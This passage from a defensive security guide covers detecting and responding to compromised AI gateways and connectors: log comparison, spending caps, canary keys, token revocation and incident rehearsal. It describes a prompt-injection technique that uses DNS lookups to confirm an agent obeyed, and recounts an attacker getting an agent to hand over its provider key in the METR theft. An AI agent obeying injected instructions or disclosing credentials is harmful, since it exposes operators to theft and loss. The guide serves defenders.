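Outsiders are often the first to notice a compromised intermediary. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, learned from a report of suspicious behaviour on 4 May 2026 that hackers had entered one of its Amazon accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Comet, which makes a similar product, learned of its own intrusion from an AI provider in October. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, explains that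 the intruder used a valid key from an inactive account with no administrator rights and obtained 29 keys through a flaw in the product's AI provider settings. An operator should therefore give every provider a security contact who answers at night.

### Signals for each kind of intermediary

| Change to look for | AI gateway | SaaS connector | OT gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Connection or DNS lookup outside the allowlist | Data sent to a new export location | Plant computer contacting an unknown outside server |
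| Source | Provider key used from an address other than the gateway's | Token used from outside the vendor's published addresses | Login from a new device or outside a maintenance window |
| Volume | Spending far above the application's usual level | Bulk queries, or a count of every record type | Many more reads, or reads of unfamiliar controllers |
| Kind of request | Models nobody has used before, or a request to list them all | Searches for words such as "password" | Commands to stop or reprogram a controller |
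| Settings | New keys, administrators or routes; higher spending limits | New scopes or user accounts | New firewall rules or remote-access accounts |
| Records | Gaps in the log | Deleted query jobs | Readings that differ from the plant's own screens |

The best signals have few innocent causes. Suppose the invented company's gateway handles 100,000 calls a day. A detector that wrongly flags one call in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it. Attempts to contact an address outside a short allowlist should be rare enough for staff to investigate each one.

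Wiz recommends recording which programs start which others on the gateway's own machine. An AI server that opens a command shell is suspicious however the attacker got in. This check works poorly if the gateway routinely starts local MCP servers, which is another reason to run those servers on separate machines. File names are less reliable evidence. On one decoy, attackers hid mining software in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

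DNS logs can reveal a successful prompt injection. Wiz saw attackers try to make agents look up a name in a domain the attackers controlled. The attackers couldn't see the agent's output, so they relied on the lookup to learn whether it had obeyed. The agent's visible answer might look normal, and the lookup might be the only sign of the injection.

### Records the intruder can't change

An intruder who controls the gateway can stop it writing log entries or make it write false ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers with stolen developer accounts can also remove billing limits and switch off alerts and logging at the AI provider. The thieves who used Drift's tokens deleted a query job to hide their activity. The log store therefore needs its own administrators, and the gateway's credentials shouldn't give access to the log store's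 settings.

An operator can find missing log entries by comparing records from both ends of a connection. If the gateway logged 40,000 model calls in a day and the provider billed for 65,000, someone probably made 25,000 calls from elsewhere with the gateway's key, or the gateway failed to log them. The same comparison works for a connector if the cloud service records each query. The log store should also raise an alarm when a normally busy gateway stops sending entries.

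Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* points out that changes to controls, such as new keys, higher limits or missing alerts, may mean the attacker has a developer's account as well as one key. If so, the attacker could create another key after that one is replaced.

### The METR theft and daily spending caps

In March 2026, an attacker stole a model provider's key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). A researcher had put an application for running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A flaw silently disabled the login check, exposing the application to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its key and got it, then added a login key to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, they used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000, which the provider had given METR for free.

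METR gives several reasons why it didn't notice. It often runs very large evaluations, and its staff were used to spurious errors about exceeding usage limits. Not all users could see on its dashboard which requests the provider was rejecting for that reason. There was no bill to attract attention, and no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The table estimates what a daily cap would have saved. It assumes the attacker wanted to spend the same amount each day, about $28,600, for 21 days, and it leaves out METR's own use of the key.

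| Daily cap | Attacker's total over 21 days | Saving | Total if someone revokes the key after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $21,000 | $579,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 | $105,000 | $495,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $420,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 | $600,000 | None | About $57,000 |

A cap saves much more if someone investigates when spending reaches it. Staff who had learned to ignore usage errors might also have ignored an error from a cap, so a separate alert should go to a named person. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can.

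A spending cap is hard to set for an organisation whose use varies as much as METR's. One cap for all of METR would have had to allow for its largest evaluation, whereas a key for one researcher's application could have had a much lower cap. Small companies with steady use can set stricter caps. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose bill, usually $180 a month, reached $82,000 over two days in February 2026. A cap of $60 a day, ten times their normal spending, would have limited the two-day total to $120.

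Victims can't count on a refund. The Mexican company says Google offered no adjustment. OpenAI did refund its API customers after attackers stole provider keys from OpenCode Console, a service that lets teams share access to AI models, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026).

The provider has to enforce the spending cap, because an attacker with the provider's key can bypass the gateway and its budgets. Accounts that the gateway or its developers use every day should not be able to raise the cap. Separate caps for each application also prevent an attacker from stopping everyone's work by using up a shared allowance. Spending caps limit financial loss but may not stop data theft, because an attacker could copy customer records without making an unusual number of model calls.

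### Planted credentials

A planted credential, or canary, is a fake key that exists only to raise an alarm when someone uses it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) reports on decoy servers that offered visitors files containing Amazon cloud credentials. The credentials belonged to a role that denied access to every service, so a thief could do no damage with them.

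The decoys handed out 52 sets of these credentials in six days. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds began trying them on Amazon Bedrock, making 19 calls to one of the cheapest models. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took another set and tried it on Bedrock after ten seconds. Amazon refused every model call, and each use of a credential triggered an alert. A separate group tried stolen credentials on Amazon's email and text-message services, making 34 calls in one second.

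Automated thieves searching for exposed files needed only ten seconds, and no person can replace a key that fast. If a company replaces its keys every night, a key stolen at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average, and even a 15-minute token lasts 90 times as long as these thieves needed. Narrow permissions and spending caps have to limit the damage until someone responds. Other thieves may wait. The intruder at Cloudflare spent days studying the customer records before exporting them.

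The invented company could put one canary among the gateway's environment variables, a different one in its key store and a third in an old support ticket. An alert would then show which of these places the intruder has read. The alert comes from outside the gateway, so an intruder there can't suppress it. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool that plants Amazon canaries in automated build processes, where the poisoned LiteLLM packages also ran.

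Whole decoy servers work on the same principle, but their location matters. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation model servers on the public internet for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, an average of about 870 a day for each decoy. Most came from automated scanning. Elzer and colleagues regard any contact with a decoy as suspicious because a decoy has no legitimate use, but nobody could investigate that many contacts. A decoy tool server inside the gateway's own network segment should get no connections, so a single one would justify waking someone.

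Canary keys miss an intruder who uses the gateway's real connections without trying any stolen keys. They can also cause false alarms if the company's own secret scanner tests the keys it finds. Once the operator has excluded such tests, a canary alert is reliable enough to justify automatically cutting off an AI gateway's outgoing connections.

### The response in order

1. **Block egress.** The operator blocks the gateway's outgoing connections and its callers at the firewall, but leaves the machine running. This stops uploads and new commands from outside. It doesn't stop a thief from using copied keys elsewhere, so a second person should start revoking access at the same time if any keys may have left.
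2. **Preserve evidence.** The operator copies the machine's memory first and then its disk. Wiz found mining software that kept running after the attackers had deleted its files, so a restart would have destroyed most of the evidence. Gridinsoft also recommends exporting usage, billing and login records.
3. **Revoke refresh tokens, sessions and access tokens.** The operator first disables the gateway's own identity at the issuer, so that the intruder can't exchange users' tokens for new ones. Revoking only the access tokens would let an intruder with a refresh token get replacements.
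4. **Replace keys from a clean system.** An intruder may be recording whatever administrators type into the gateway, as the attackers did in RAGFlow.
5. **Replace credentials found in exposed data.** If the intruder could read support tickets, the passwords in those tickets need replacing too.
6. **Rebuild.** The operator installs the gateway on a new machine from a version known to be clean. Removing the malware alone would have left METR's attacker with a working login key.
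7. **Restore access piece by piece.** The operator reconnects one service at a time, starting with low-risk reading, and watches each for a while before adding the next.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises reviewing every credential, MCP connection and service that a compromised gateway could reach. The reach inventory supplies that list. Without one, the operator would have to build it during the incident, possibly from a machine the intruder controls.

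Whether to revoke a compromised key before or after creating its replacement is debatable. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after the OpenCode breach, the security firm Safeguard advised users to create new keys before revoking the old ones. This avoids an outage and is reasonable for a key that may have leaked but shows no sign of misuse, provided the replacement takes minutes. If an attacker is already using the key, the operator should revoke it first and accept the outage. Unit 42 has handled cases in which criminals began reselling access through stolen credentials within minutes, with nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them.

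Safeguard also recommends testing each old key to confirm that the provider rejects it. If the provider still accepts the key, someone revoked the wrong one or the change hasn't taken effect.

A SaaS customer has to begin by disabling the connector's integration account and revoking its grants, because it can't block outgoing connections from the vendor's servers or copy their memory. It should then ask the vendor and the cloud service for their logs. In a plant, the operator should first close the path between the gateway and the office network, because the controllers can usually run without it. Before cutting connections closer to the equipment, the operator needs advice from the process engineers, preferably obtained before any incident.

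### Shared signals and tokens that outlive revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that an application can send to cancel a token. When the application cancels a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports this. Lodderstedt's final draft of the standard warns that some servers may learn of the cancellation later than others. NHI Mgmt Group adds that a successful reply doesn't prove that every copy of the token has stopped working, because another service may have stored the session.

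The longest delays in cutting off access come from services that check tokens offline, because they accept cancelled tokens until they expire. The developer guide *Revoking Access* advises the issuer to refuse to renew cancelled tokens and, where possible, to send every service a list of them. Each service would then have to keep the list and check tokens against it.

Shared signals let the issuer notify services when something changes, so the services don't have to check every token with the issuer. The main standard is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which the OpenID Foundation approved in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for events such as a revoked session, a changed credential or a new risk level of low, medium or high. Each message identifies its issuer, intended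 recipient and subject, which can be a person, program, device or session, and usually includes the time of the event.

If the invented company's security team disables the gateway, the issuer could send a session-revoked message to all six cloud services. Each service would then reject the gateway's tokens, even if they had ten minutes left. The services have to support CAEP, act on the messages, and receive them directly, because a hostile gateway could discard any sent through it. A companion profile for helping different products work together was still unfinished in September 2026, when the working group sent it back for changes, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

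Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP, has been generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). It covers intermediaries much less fully than it covers people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it supports programs only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface for data in its cloud services. It also excludes managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud creates and maintains for programs, so a gateway that uses one would get no benefit.

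The table shows how long a stolen credential could work after the operator acts.

| Credential and check | Longest remaining access |
|---|---|
| Access token, checked with the issuer on every call | Seconds, if all the issuer's servers have the update |
| 15-minute access token, checked offline | 15 minutes |
| One-hour access token, checked offline | One hour |
| Access token covered by Microsoft's signals | Usually almost none, but up to 15 minutes |
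| 28-hour access token, if the signal never arrives | 28 hours |
| Refresh token that nobody revoked | Until it expires, possibly months |

The 15-minute delay in the fourth row comes from Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which attributes it to the time an event takes to spread. At worst, then, the signals are no faster than waiting for a 15-minute token to expire. Microsoft also gives these sessions tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, relying on events to end access when necessary. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. For an intermediary, combining short-lived tokens with signals is safer, because the expiry time still limits the damage if a signal fails.

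### Fail-closed and fail-open

When a control can't work properly, it fails closed if it blocks requests and fails open if it lets them through. METR's researcher had put a login in front of the application, but the login failed open. LiteLLM's MCP gateway similarly accepted callers whose tokens had failed its check.

Checks on identity and permission should fail closed, as they do at PayPal. This causes an outage whenever the policy service stops, so the operator needs a spare policy service and a way for staff to do urgent work without the gateway. Content filters can sometimes fail open for harmless reads, provided the gateway raises an alarm and records which requests went unchecked. The gateway can keep running while someone repairs a broken canary service.

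A plant's gateway should refuse new setpoints when it can't check them, while the controller keeps the tank at its last safe temperature. If the controller shut down whenever the gateway failed, an attacker could stop production by crashing the gateway.

Configuration files don't show how a system behaves when part of it breaks, so the operator should switch off the policy service in a test copy and confirm that the gateway refuses a call. An automated test should also try to enter the live system without logging in. If such a test had run every hour, it could have exposed METR's problem within an hour instead of days.

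### A rehearsal with pass marks

No established standard specifies how quickly a company should cut off an AI gateway. The targets below are starting points for the fictional company, whose gateway uses tokens that expire after 15 minutes.

| Measure | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Someone uses a planted key from an outside machine without warning the team | 5 minutes |
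| Time to block egress | The gateway tries to contact the company's test server | 10 minutes after the alert |
| Time to list reach | The team lists every credential, service and data store without logging in to the gateway | 15 minutes |
| Time to revoke | The tester tries copies of old keys, refresh tokens and access tokens at every service | All rejected within 45 minutes, including the wait for offline tokens |
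| Evidence | An investigator reconstructs the tester's actions from the separate log store | Every planted action found |
| Work without the gateway | Staff issue a refund, answer a customer and read a shared document | All three done within an hour |
| Time to restore | The team rebuilds the gateway and reconnects one low-risk service | 4 hours |

The tester should keep copies of test credentials from before the exercise, because the team's list may omit a token it forgot to revoke. Some exercises should start with a mock phone call from a provider, to check whether the message reaches someone who can act.

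Testing work without the gateway is likely to produce the most surprises. Employees may be able to open the billing system directly, but a nightly report may stop because its only credential was on the gateway. For each service that stops, the company can set up another route, write instructions for doing the work by hand, or decide that the service can wait. Any alternative route needs its own narrow credentials, since an emergency key with access to everything would recreate the gateway's risk.

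The company can practise on a copy of the gateway first, then disconnect the real one during a quiet hour. A plant can combine this with its fallback test during planned maintenance, with an engineer ready to stop the exercise. If the team fails any measure, it should fix the cause and test that measure again. It should rerun the whole exercise when the gateway gains a major service or when the person who knows how to revoke its keys leaves.
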